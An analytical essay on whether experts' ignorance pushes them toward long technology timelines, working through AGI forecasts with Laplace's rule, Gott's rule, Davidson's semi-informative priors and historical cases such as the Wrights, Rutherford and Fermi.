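# Does Deep Ignorance Push Experts Toward Stating Long Timelines?

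## The claim and how it can be tested

A technology timeline is a forecast of when people will first do something that nobody can do yet, such as fly a machine heavier than air, run a fusion plant at a profit, or build a computer that thinks as well as a person. Funders and governments ask specialists for these forecasts because laws and research programmes take years to prepare. Specialists often answer "decades", and some add that they have no idea how anyone will solve the problem. These two statements are in tension, because someone who doesn't know how a problem will be solved should also be unsure when, and should allow for it happening either earlier or later than they guess.

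Most of the debate on this question concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) states the claim most clearly. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and he wrote the essay mainly to explain why people put off preparing for AGI. He argues that a fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, and he expects no such signal before AGI. One of his other arguments concerns predictions of when AGI will arrive.

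Yudkowsky thinks that when a researcher confidently says a technology is fifty years away, the researcher is usually expressing a state of mind, "Well, I don't see how to do the thing". People are in that state fifty years before the event, but also two years before, as he believes Wilbur Wright was about flight and Enrico Fermi, roughly, about nuclear fission. So he thinks the phrase "fifty years" carries very little information about the date. He doesn't treat it as a sign that the event is close either, since people were also saying "fifty years" about AGI sixty years ago. To know that AGI is decades off, a person would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to get, and that insight tends to arrive along with the solution. The date also depends on what the best-informed people in the world know, while most forecasters rely on their own average knowledge.

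Yudkowsky supports this with a story about a conference where most of a panel of eminent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which a recent result had been 50 or 60%. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence was not based on a model of progress, because anyone who can say what ten years of research will fail to produce should be able to readily list what two years will fail to produce.

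The panel may have had no grounds for its confidence, but its silence doesn't establish that. Zvi Mowshowitz (2017), in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, endorsed the essay's central point but thought this part unfair. To find the *least* impressive impossible feat, a panellist has to search a huge set of feats on the spot, decide what "very confident" means, and risk his reputation on the result, so it is natural for him to be silent while he thinks. Mowshowitz also denied that a long-range view must yield two-year predictions. Someone may believe that AGI needs an entirely different kind of thought from anything in current machine learning, which supports a late date but gives almost no basis for predictions about dishwashers.

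The newest version of the claim is more even-handed. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is a long way off, and adds that nobody knows it is imminent either. Any ignorance that undermines a confident forecast of 2070 also undermines a confident forecast of 2029.

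### Centre and spread

Suppose that in 2026 two engineers, Ruth and Karl, each forecast when someone will first build a certain machine. Both give 2066 as their *median date*, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. Ruth knows how to build the machine and that the work takes about forty years, and she allows for an error of roughly a quarter of that time either way. Karl has no idea how anyone will build it, and an error by a factor of five wouldn't astonish him.

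| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2066 | 2066 |
| 80% interval | 2058 to 2076 | 2034 to 2226 |
| Chance by 2036 | practically nil | 13% |
| Chance by 2046 | about 1 in 30,000 | 29% |

The figures assume that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The *80% interval* runs from the date with 10% cumulative probability to the date with 90%, and measures how widely a forecast spreads. The *near-term probability* is the chance the forecaster gives to the event happening within a stated short period, such as the next ten years. A journalist who asks only for a date will print the same number for both engineers. But a regulator deciding whether rules must be ready by 2036 can ignore Ruth's machine but not Karl's.

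Karl's forecast is also *right-skewed*, meaning it has a long tail of late dates, so the most likely single year comes before the median. His most likely year is about 2034, his median is 2066, and the average of all his possible dates, weighted by their probability, is about 2114. Forecasts of this kind tend to have this shape because the event can't happen before today but can happen arbitrarily late. If someone loosely asks Karl "when do you expect it?", all three years are defensible answers based on the same forecast.

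### Three propositions

The complaint that ignorance makes experts say "decades" can mean three things:

- Ignorance should widen a forecast.
- Ignorance may legitimately move the median date later.
- Experts turn ignorance into a late date and, on the strength of it, deny that the event could come soon.

Only the denial is an error, and critics who set out to show the denial often produce evidence of one of the other two.

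It is hard to dispute that ignorance should widen a forecast, but even a very wide forecast can give the near years a small chance. One reader who commented beneath Yudkowsky's essay described an earlier view of AGI as nearly uniform over the next century, with 5% left over for all later time. That forecast gives the next ten years about 9.5%. So an expert who says "I don't know how this will happen, but I'm 90% sure it won't happen within ten years" may be responding to ignorance correctly. But if an expert says he couldn't begin to name a median date and also puts the chance within ten years below one in ten thousand, ignorance can't justify the second claim. He needs to know something that rules out the near years, and he should be able to say what it is.

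Ignorance can legitimately move an expert's median date later, though this sounds like an excuse. When a researcher finds that the approach she expected to reach the goal won't work, she learns that she knew less than she thought. Her early dates lose most of their support, and her median moves later. The next section works out how far ignorance alone can move a date.

Another comment on Yudkowsky's essay, by the head of MIRI's Agent Foundations team, weakens his central observation that "fifty years" sounds the same from fifty years away and from two. It asks the reader to picture someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even after a hundred failures or just before the roll that succeeds. The roller can foresee that his last forecast will be badly wrong, but he can't prevent it, and his reasoning contains no mistake. An unchanging answer is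 therefore no proof of bad forecasting. But the same roller gives the very next roll a 5% chance and the next ten rolls 40%. If he said "twenty more rolls, so certainly not in the next ten", he would be making the error, and the only way to detect it is to ask him about the next ten.

A careful author can move from one statement to the other within a single document. In a 2015 study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that people know very little about when machines will be able to do most human jobs. His own 70% interval was roughly 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. If he split the remaining 30% equally between the two ends, he gave the first ten years about a 15% chance. Yet elsewhere in the study he "confidently" predicted no such machine within ten years. The two statements are consistent if "confidently"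 means 85%, but few readers would take it that way. No such machine appeared in those ten years, which was the likely outcome whether the true chance was 15% or 1%.

### Other reasons for a late date

The simplest alternative to ignorance as an explanation for a late date is that the expert knows of real obstacles. Mowshowitz lists many respectable reasons to think AGI is distant: progress may be near its limits, the problems may get exponentially harder, profitable research may lead away from general intelligence, or civilisation may collapse first. An expert who holds one of these views isn't basing a late date on ignorance. However, *Technology Forecasting*, by the essayist Gwern, describes how pessimists tend to fix on one route to a technology, treat every step along it as necessary, and conclude from one hard step that the whole technology will fail. A route with four steps, each with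 an even chance of success, works about 6% of the time. With ten independent routes of that kind, the chance that at least one works is nearly half. An expert's knowledge of the obstacles on one route therefore supports a late date only if the other routes are as bad.

Reputation could also produce late dates, even from experts whose private beliefs are sensible. Mowshowitz argues that people who say AGI is near look foolish if they are wrong and get little credit if they are right, because by then nobody cares. AI researchers have a particular reason to worry about looking foolish. By Muehlhauser's reading of the field's history, few experts after about 1973 talked of human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had watched earlier optimism fail. Unlike the explanation under test, this one implies that cautious experts should give nearer dates in private or in an anonymous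 survey than in public, which can be checked.

Some experts who are asked when a machine will be able to do a job may instead predict when machines will be doing it. The two questions are easy to confuse, and adoption often trails invention by decades. There is little direct evidence on how often experts confuse them when forecasting AI. But Muehlhauser complains that forecasts rarely define their target, and his own definitions show how much it can vary. One requires a machine that can match the median worker in 95% of occupations after six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. Another requires 70% of occupations, with a year of training, at human cost. A forecaster with a single set of beliefs about technical progress could expect those two machines to arrive many years apart.

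Yudkowsky offers another mechanism. He suspects that experts who say "decades" are estimating how long the job would take with today's tools, because they struggle with those tools all day. He once asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go before a computer science graduate could reproduce in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years. If tools improve that fast, the difficulty of this year's work is a poor basis for predicting a date twenty years away. This is a bias in measuring difficulty, so even experts who know a great deal could have it. Asking a forecaster with this bias to picture the tools of five years from now should lead him to give an earlier date.

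Muehlhauser's own suspicion is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's claim, because it accepts that ignorance affects the date people name but disputes the direction. He suggests that people who have no idea name a date 10 to 50 years away, because anything sooner seems unreasonable without a clear path and anything later seems overconfident without specific obstacles in mind. The largest early collection of AI forecasts fits this fairly well. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common, among experts and non-experts alike. On this evidence, people who don't know tend to give an answer closer to twenty years than to fifty. However, these were mostly people who had chosen to publish a prediction, and those who expect nothing for a century have less reason to publish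 one.

### What to ask of each case

With this many explanations in play, a late date proves nothing by itself. Five questions help to separate them.

The claim is about ignorance, so there should be some record of what the forecasters said they did not know. A forecaster who says "I don't see how to do it" may give the same date as one who says "I can name three things that stand in the way," but only the first is citing ignorance, so the two forecasts should be judged differently.

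It can be hard to tell what date an expert gave. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, takes "AI will arrive in about 2045" to mean that AI becomes more likely than not in 2045. From a remark such as "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050", AI Impacts infers only that the speaker thinks AI is less likely than not by 2050, since the speaker might say the same of 2065. Armstrong and Sotala read the statements differently, and AI Impacts concedes that either reading could mislead.

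**What chance did they give to the near years?** Ruth and Karl have the same headline forecast but give the near years different chances, so this question bears most directly on the error. Old forecasts rarely include this number. A forecast of "fifty years" with no probabilities attached is compatible with a 15% chance in the next decade and with no chance at all, and a critic who assumes the second is assuming the error they are trying to prove.

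**Does the answer change when the question is reworded?** A date that rests on knowledge should stay the same when the question is reworded, while one made up to satisfy the questioner may move by decades. AI researchers' answers moved that much when a survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. One practitioner who replied to Yudkowsky, and who thought AI was probably further off than he did, admitted that her guesses contradicted one another when people pressed her for dates. Such instability shows that a date is unreliable, but not that it is too late.

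One way to test the claim is to compare experts' forecasts with what happened, but one outcome can't refute a probability. Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and explained that he meant 10%, so the fact that it happened doesn't show he was wrong. The selection of cases is a worse problem. Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, noticed that writers keep returning to the same few stories of flight and fission. He guessed that a determined search would turn up a handful of such failures almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. A fair test also has to count the times experts said "fifty years" and fifty years went by, and the times they said "soon" and were wrong. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* does set flight beside fusion power, which has been "twenty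 years away" for half a century.

AGI has not been built yet, so we can't check forecasts against the outcome, only look at how they have changed. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, went from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to If Anyone Builds It. Large swings are normal when people know little. A long run of changes in the same direction would be stronger evidence of a bias toward long timelines, because forecasters who see their date keep moving earlier should adjust for the trend. Two changes are too few to show such a bias.

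## What ignorance alone implies about a date

If the future has no end, someone who knows nothing about when an event will happen can't express that ignorance by giving every future year the same probability, because the probabilities would not add up to 100%. At one in a million per year, the first two million years already add up to 200%, and at zero per year, the total is zero.

Spreading the probability evenly over future years requires choosing a last year, and that choice determines the forecast. An even spread over the next century gives the next ten years a 10% chance. Over a thousand years the chance is 1%, and over a million years it is one in 100,000. Someone who chooses a million years to avoid ruling anything out is therefore almost certain that the event won't happen in the next ten.

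Another option is to spread the probability evenly over ratios of time. A *log-uniform* distribution gives a wait of 1 to 10 years the same chance as a wait of 10 to 100 years, or of 100 to 1,000. It appeals to people who want to represent ignorance because it is *scale-invariant*. A forecaster with no idea of the time scale should reach the same conclusions whether he counts in months or in centuries, and the physicist Edwin Jaynes worked out that this requires a probability density proportional to 1/t, as Caves (2000) explains in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. There are infinitely many factors of ten in both directions, so this distribution can't add up to 100% either unless the forecaster picks a shortest and a longest wait. With limits of one year and a thousand years, the chance within ten years is a third. If he lowers the shortest wait to a day, without having learned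 anything new, the chance rises to 64%.

So an *ignorance prior*, a probability distribution meant to represent little or no specific knowledge of when an event will happen, must still be based on at least one fact. The one forecasters usually have is how long people have already tried and failed.

### From failed years to a date

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. Under these assumptions, the probability of a sunrise tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2), the fraction of sunrises in the record after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure. This is Laplace's *rule of succession*. Zabell (1989) used philosophers'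 long debate over the rule to examine how far probability can explain induction.

For a technology that nobody has built, the recurring event is a year of failure. After N failed years, the next year also fails with probability (N + 1)/(N + 2). If it does, the year after that fails with probability (N + 2)/(N + 3), and so on. Multiplying the first t of these fractions cancels nearly everything and leaves (N + 1)/(N + t + 1) as the probability of t more failed years.

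This answer depends on the unit of time. In Sevilla and Erdil (2022), *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, two seismologists have seen no earthquake for a decade and want the chance of another quiet decade. The first counts the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. The second counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They have the same evidence, but they started from different assumptions without noticing. (People in judgement experiments are also swayed by how a question divides up the possibilities.) As the seismologists cut time into ever finer pieces, the answer settles at exactly one half. For T years of failure and t further years, the same limit is T/(T + t). The chance of success within the next t years is whatever remains:

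**t/(t + T)**

The same formula follows from assuming that success has a constant but unknown *hazard rate*, λ, and that all values of λ were equally plausible at the start. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant rate, the chance of getting through T years without success is e^(−λT). After T years of failure, the probability density of λ is therefore T·e^(−λT), which concentrates on rates around 1/T or lower. Averaging e^(−λt), the chance of t more years without success, over that density gives T/(T + t).

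Treating all rates as equally plausible isn't quite neutral. Sevilla and Erdil first tried the scale-invariant prior for rates, which is proportional to 1/λ. With no successes on record, it puts so much weight on tiny rates that the chance of no success is 100% for any period, however long. They avoid this by adding one "virtual success" to the record, and they acknowledge that this makes low rates artificially unlikely. So a stricter form of ignorance yields no date, and the usable formula has some optimism built in. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula will give poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and people have only been trying for a short time.

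### Gott's argument and its limits

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, arrived at the same formula by thinking about the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969 when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's lifetime. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

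Gott (1993) turned this into a general rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. Something that has lasted T years will last at least Y times as long again with probability 1/(1 + Y). Setting Y to t/T gives a probability of t/(t + T) that it ends within the next t years. For an unsolved problem, T is how long people have been trying and failing to solve it.

Caves objects that Gott's rule can't be universal, because it gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday one chance in three of living past 150. He traces the error to the assumption that your visit is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's life, which is reasonable only before you know its age. Once you know the age, you have learned only that the total lifetime is longer than that, and what to expect next depends on what you already believed about such lifetimes. Gott's predictions follow if the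 prior density of the total lifetime falls off as one over its square, and Caves shows that this prior suits a person who can't identify any time scale for the thing, past or future.

His second paper on the subject, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), includes a case that resembles waiting for an invention. The Chicago White Sox had last won baseball's World Series in 1917. In 1996 Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, which they did. Someone who knew only that about thirty clubs compete each year, and gave each an equal chance, would have said 26%. One win doesn't show that 26% was the better figure, but the number of clubs is better evidence of how often a club wins than the length of its drought.

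Gott tested his rule on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, and later reported that his 95% intervals had succeeded for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided. Caves's analysis explains why the success rate was bound to be roughly 95%. Across many leaders observed at an arbitrary moment, about half will be in the first half of their time in office, whatever makes leaders last. The result therefore doesn't show that the rule is a good guide to one particular leader whose age, health and constitution you know.

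The formula therefore suits someone forecasting a new technology who knows when people started trying to develop it but can't say how long such efforts typically take. A forecaster who does have a typical duration should use it in the forecast.

### AI research after seventy years

Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. By 2026 they had worked for 70 years without producing AGI. To someone who knew only those two facts, the formula with T = 70 gives these chances:

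| Years after 2026 | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 6.7% |
| 8 | about 10% |
| 10 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 70 | 50% |
| 630 | 90% |

The median date is 2096, and the 80% interval runs from about 2034 to 2656. The distribution is strongly right-skewed, since the most likely year is always the next one.

These figures help test what an expert means by "seventy years", but they aren't a forecast anyone should adopt, because nobody in 2026 is that ignorant about AI. An expert who says "seventy years" because he has no idea should also give the next ten years a chance of about one in eight. If he gives them less than 1%, he is claiming to know something, and so is a colleague who gives them 50%.

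The test also works for other medians. If a median of M years rests only on ignorance, the chance of the event within t years is t/(t + M). A median of twenty years should therefore come with a 33% chance in the next ten years, a median of fifty years with 17%, and a median of a hundred years with 9%.

To check that the result doesn't depend on one formula, we can try other distributions with the same median of 70 years. An even spread over the next 140 years gives the first ten years a probability of about 7%. A constant, known hazard rate gives them 9.4%. A log-uniform distribution over the total length of the effort, from the 70 years already gone to a maximum of 280, gives 9.6%. All three fall between 7% and 12.5%. A forecaster can get well below that range by using a narrower distribution, but that means claiming to know the date more precisely.

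When Muehlhauser made his forecast in 2015, AI research was 59 years old, so the formula gives a 70% interval of about 10 to 334 years. His interval, 10 to 120 years, starts in the same place but ends much sooner, because he claimed to know that AGI probably wouldn't take several centuries.

The formula also shows how far ignorance alone can move a date. In 1966, after ten years of failure, the median was ten years away, in 1976. In 1996 it was 2036, and by 2026 it was 2096. Each failed year moves the date two years later, so a receding date can be an honest response to failure. Someone rolling the twenty-sided die knows the odds, so each failed roll moves the date only one roll later. Real AI forecasts look more like the die. Muehlhauser, judging a chart of published forecasts by eye, thought the median had moved about one year later per calendar year. That would fit forecasters who believed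 in a steady hazard rate, but it would also fit people who always name a date a comfortable distance away.

### What happens when a forecast gets wider

Whether more uncertainty raises the chance of an early date depends on what the forecaster holds fixed while he widens the forecast. The lognormal distribution, which Ruth and Karl both use for their forecasts, illustrates this. A number called sigma sets its width. With a median of 20 years, a sigma of 0.5 gives an 80% interval of about 11 to 38 years, a sigma of 1 gives 6 to 72, and a sigma of 1.5 gives 3 to 137.

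| Sigma | Median held at 20 years: chance within 5 years | Most likely year held at 5: median | Most likely year held at 5: chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 6.4 years | 31% |
| 1 | 8% | 13.6 years | 16% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 47 years | 7% |

Becoming less certain can raise or lower a forecaster's near-term probability, depending on whether he started from a median or a most likely date. If he is sure of his median but admits that he has been too precise, he moves down the second column, and his near-term probability grows about sixtyfold. If he started with year five as the machine's most likely arrival date and then admits how much could delay it, he moves down the last two columns. His median rises from 6.4 years to 47, and his probability for the first five years falls from 31% to 7%.

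People seldom say which quantity they are holding fixed. One AI researcher, commenting under an essay that urged readers to hold broad timelines, gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. The researcher added that taking other people's views into account made the distribution "a bit wider with a correspondingly longer median". The word "correspondingly" suggests that widening a distribution makes its median later, but it needn't. In this case the median probably moved because many of the other people expect later dates. The researcher also said that deferring to others raised the chance of a very early date, which is compatible with a later median. A lognormal forecast that fits the original two figures gives about a 6% chance of full automation within the first year. Widening it to a sigma of 1.3 and moving its median from five years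 to six raises that chance to 8%, while the chance within five years drops from 50% to 44%. Someone who heard only that the median had moved later could wrongly infer that every early date had become less likely.

### Semi-informative priors

The most thorough attempt to forecast AGI from near-ignorance is Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson considers what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had received only yearly figures on the inputs to AI research and the news that AGI had not yet arrived. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

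He begins with Laplace's rule, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 after 64 years without success. He then rejects it because someone using it at Dartmouth in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure rises to 99% if each trial is a month rather than a year. A forecaster can be ignorant about AI and still know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

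Davidson makes four choices explicit. The *start date* determines which failures count. A *trial* can be a calendar year or an increase in some input, such as researchers' time or computing power. The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of *virtual successes* determines how fast repeated failure lowers the forecast, and he usually sets it to one. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the model as a sequence of coin tosses, each with the same fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI.

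With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(300 + n). This is almost the same as using t/(t + T) and pretending that the field had already failed for about 300 years before 1956. At the end of 2026, this version gives a 2.6% chance of success in the next ten years instead of 12.5%, and a median wait of about 370 years instead of 70. The added pessimism comes entirely from a belief about how hard such projects are.

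Davidson bases that belief on four comparisons. Scientific fields have often achieved their central aims, and in his list of 11 successes the median time was 75 years. After adjusting for the failures this list leaves out, he gets a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. Researchers in 2020 were also trying to build many other transformative technologies, and they can't all be likely to arrive soon, which suggests a figure below 1/100. Developments that transform work and society have been very rare, which gives him an upper limit of 1/130. Finally, notable mathematical conjectures were resolved at a rate of about 1/170 per year. He calls all four arguments fairly weak, and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300.

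His chances of AGI by 2036 also depend heavily on what he counts as a trial:

| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researchers' time | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The 2000 start date reflects the view that serious attempts became possible only once computing power comparable to a brain's was affordable. He averages over models, giving 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, though he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%.

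The numbers rise down the table because researchers and computing power were growing fast, so the coming years would contain far more trials than earlier ones. Even a forecaster who knows nothing else has to choose between measuring effort and measuring calendar time. Suppose the total effort ever spent on a problem doubles every ten years. If we apply t/(t + T) to effort, the median falls where total effort has doubled, which is ten years away. When we applied it to calendar years, the median was seventy years away. A comment on the forum version, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, makes a different argument for a similar result. If the number of people who ask about AI's timing grows exponentially, a typical one of them lives about one doubling time before the end. This argument has the same weakness as Gott's, because we know roughly how far the growth has already gone.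 Still, it is a good reason not to treat calendar time as the neutral choice.

The harshest objection came from a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, who called the approach useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" that anyone could sensibly assign a probability. The commenter is right about the wording, but Davidson's approach doesn't depend on it. He argues that readers can treat the resulting distribution over total effort as the basic assumption and choose it by asking, for instance, how likely success was in the first hundred years. His central estimate implies a 25% chance for that period, which is still a guess, but one that people can debate.

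Davidson also acknowledges that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, since AGI may need several steps in order. When he modelled such a sequence, the chances in the early years were much lower, but after a few decades the two models agreed to within a factor of two, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that only one does. A more serious weakness is that the framework excludes all evidence about how close AI has come to AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. AI has advanced so much since then that the same omission may now make them too low.

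One of his results applies to experts who expect a late date because past attempts have failed. Within the framework, decades without AGI can't push the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% unless a person believed before the research began that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. An expert who says "people have tried since 1956 and failed, so there is almost no chance in the next fifteen years" is therefore relying on an unstated belief about how hard AGI is.

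### Humility and the choice of measure

In a 2022 forum discussion, a poster gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 50 years and more than a 25% chance of taking more than 500 years. A critic asked for more humility, a kind of appeal about timelines that Yudkowsky had already satirised through a character named Humbali. The poster answered that humility means having a wide distribution, as this one was, and that where it is centred is irrelevant. The critic replied that a faraway median means near certainty that AGI isn't coming soon. The poster responded that the same objection applies to a close median, which means high confidence that AGI isn't coming late.

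Taken literally, the critic's claim is false. Three distributions with a median of 200 years give different probabilities that the event happens in the next ten years. The probability is 2.5% if the date is spread evenly over the next 400 years, 4.8% under the formula t/(t + M), and 22% under a log-uniform distribution from one year to 40,000. None of these amounts to near certainty that the event won't happen in that time, although 2.5% comes fairly close.

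The retort holds if we compare waits by their ratio to the median. Under t/(t + M), the wait has a one in eleven chance of being less than a tenth of the median, and the same chance of being more than ten times the median. The symmetry disappears if we count in years, because the wait can fall short of the median by at most 200 years but can exceed it by thousands.

A third participant said that both sides were using "humility" without choosing a measure. No uniform distribution over endless time exists, no scale-free one adds up to 100%, and calling one forecast more spread out than another requires deciding whether to measure spread in years or in ratios. This participant argued for using knowledge of the world to make that decision. The three figures for a median of 200 years support this, since they differ almost ninefold and humility alone gives no reason to choose one over the others.

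Some forecasts still require more knowledge than others. In 2022 AI research was 66 years old, so t/(t + T) gave AGI a 43% chance within 50 years and a 12% chance of taking more than 500. The same formula would give a chance below 10% within 50 years only if the run of failures were longer than 450 years. The post's author was therefore claiming to know a good deal about how hard AGI is, and gave reasons, including how little neuroscientists understand about the brain.

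The third participant also suggested a way to keep the word useful. A forecaster could choose a starting distribution using only the simplest arguments, then be suspicious of long arguments that move him far from it. Davidson's procedure comes close to this. When someone asked why that particular median was overconfident, the critic pointed to expert opinion, recent language models and the lack of good arguments that AGI was far away. The questioner replied that the complaint now made sense, because it was about ignored evidence.

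## Old forecasts of flight, fission, fusion and thinking machines

Yudkowsky's evidence that people say "fifty years" just before success is mainly one remark by Wilbur Wright and two by Enrico Fermi. He also compares AI researchers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic power "moonshine". Collections of bad predictions often also include a New York Times editorial about flying machines.

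| Who and when | Statement | How we know of it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, August 1901 | Men won't fly for fifty years, or "within our lifetime" | His own later accounts | The Wrights flew in December 1903 |
| New York Times, 9 October 1903 | A working flying machine might take one to ten million years | The printed editorial | The Wrights flew 69 days later |
| Rutherford, September 1933 | Looking for power in the transformation of atoms is "moonshine" | Newspaper reports of a speech | First chain reaction in December 1942 |
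| Fermi, early 1939 | A chain reaction is a "remote possibility", meaning 10% | A colleague's later recollection | First chain reaction in December 1942 |
| Fermi, about 1940 | Net power from fission is fifty years off, if possible at all | Yudkowsky's memory, without a citation | A reactor first generated useful electricity in 1951 |

### Flight

Wilbur certainly said something like this, but recollections of the number differ. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes him as confessing in 1908 that he had told Orville "that man would not fly for 50 years". In a written account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he recalled predicting that men would fly some day but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered "a thousand years", and Time magazine has since printed that figure as Wilbur's own words. Wilbur's two versions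 are roughly consistent, because he was 34 and Orville about 30 when he made the prediction, and fifty years would have covered most of the rest of their lives. The thousand years looks like an exaggeration that arose in later retelling.

The brothers had just spent a discouraging summer with a new glider that produced much less lift than they had calculated, and Wilbur wrote that they doubted they would ever resume their experiments. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* reports that an invitation to lecture to a society of engineers made Wilbur review all their work, and that the brothers then built a wind tunnel and tested 38 model wings, each at 45 angles. By mid-December they had traced much of the problem to Smeaton's coefficient, a number in the formula for lift that engineers had trusted for almost 150 years.

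Wilbur made his prediction about four months before he found the mistake that had prompted it. This fits Yudkowsky's "I don't see how to do the thing" very well. But the prediction was a remark to his brother after a bad summer, and we don't know what chance he would have given to flight within the next few years if someone had asked.

The Times editorial is the best documented of the five statements and the least useful. The editors wrote it two days after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, a rival of the Wrights, fell into the Potomac. News Talk 1130's *The Arrogant Prediction* (2022) reprints the key passage, which reasons from the evolution of birds. If a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with no wings needs ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to build a machine that flies. The estimate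 was mockery and came from journalists, so it tells us little about how experts handle ignorance.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb is a better example of an expert who was nearly certain. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe*, recounts how Newcomb argued in the same month that man could not fly. But Newcomb thought he knew why flight wouldn't work, so he was relying on false knowledge rather than citing ignorance. Kelly, the Wrights' authorised biographer, also describes how the press didn't believe in the flights even after they had taken place, so some of the famous disbelief about flight wasn't forecasting.

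### Fission

Rutherford made his moonshine remark in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The Times of London reported that he first called the transformation of atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". He was talking about firing particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles miss, and he was right that this method uses far more energy than it yields. Yudkowsky describes the remark as a dismissal of net energy from fission, but nobody discovered fission until December 1938. Rutherford's mistake was to speak as if physicists would never find another method. Gwern describes this habit of judging a technology by one route. Rutherford named no date, so his remark isn't a timeline.

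Fermi's "remote possibility" comes from the recollections of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists had just learned that uranium nuclei can split, and they wanted to know whether a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. Fermi put the chance at 10%, and Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, replied that ten per cent isn't remote if people may die of it. Fermi was estimating whether a chain reaction was physically possible, not how long it would take to build one. He took the 10% seriously enough to test it, and within weeks he and other experimenters at Columbia had detected the neutrons. Yudkowsky presents the same figure as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which is arithmetically correct but makes Fermi sound more closed-minded than he was.

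Yudkowsky admits that he didn't keep the citation for Fermi's "fifty years", and without one the remark shouldn't count. Even if Fermi said it, the usual comparison with the 1942 reactor is wrong, because the remark concerned net power and that reactor at first produced about half a watt. A reactor generated useful electricity in 1951, so Fermi would have been speaking eleven years before the event, not two, and his forecast would have been about four decades too late.

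### Short dates for unsolved problems

Wilbur Wright is therefore the only one of these experts who is well documented as giving a distant date for something he didn't yet know how to do, and which then happened almost at once. Experts who erred the other way are easy to find. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a method for releasing fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. His wording shows that he didn't know the method, yet he gave a short date. No fusion power plant was running in 1975, or in 2025. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers delivered to it, but the lasers drew far more energy from the grid than the pellet released.

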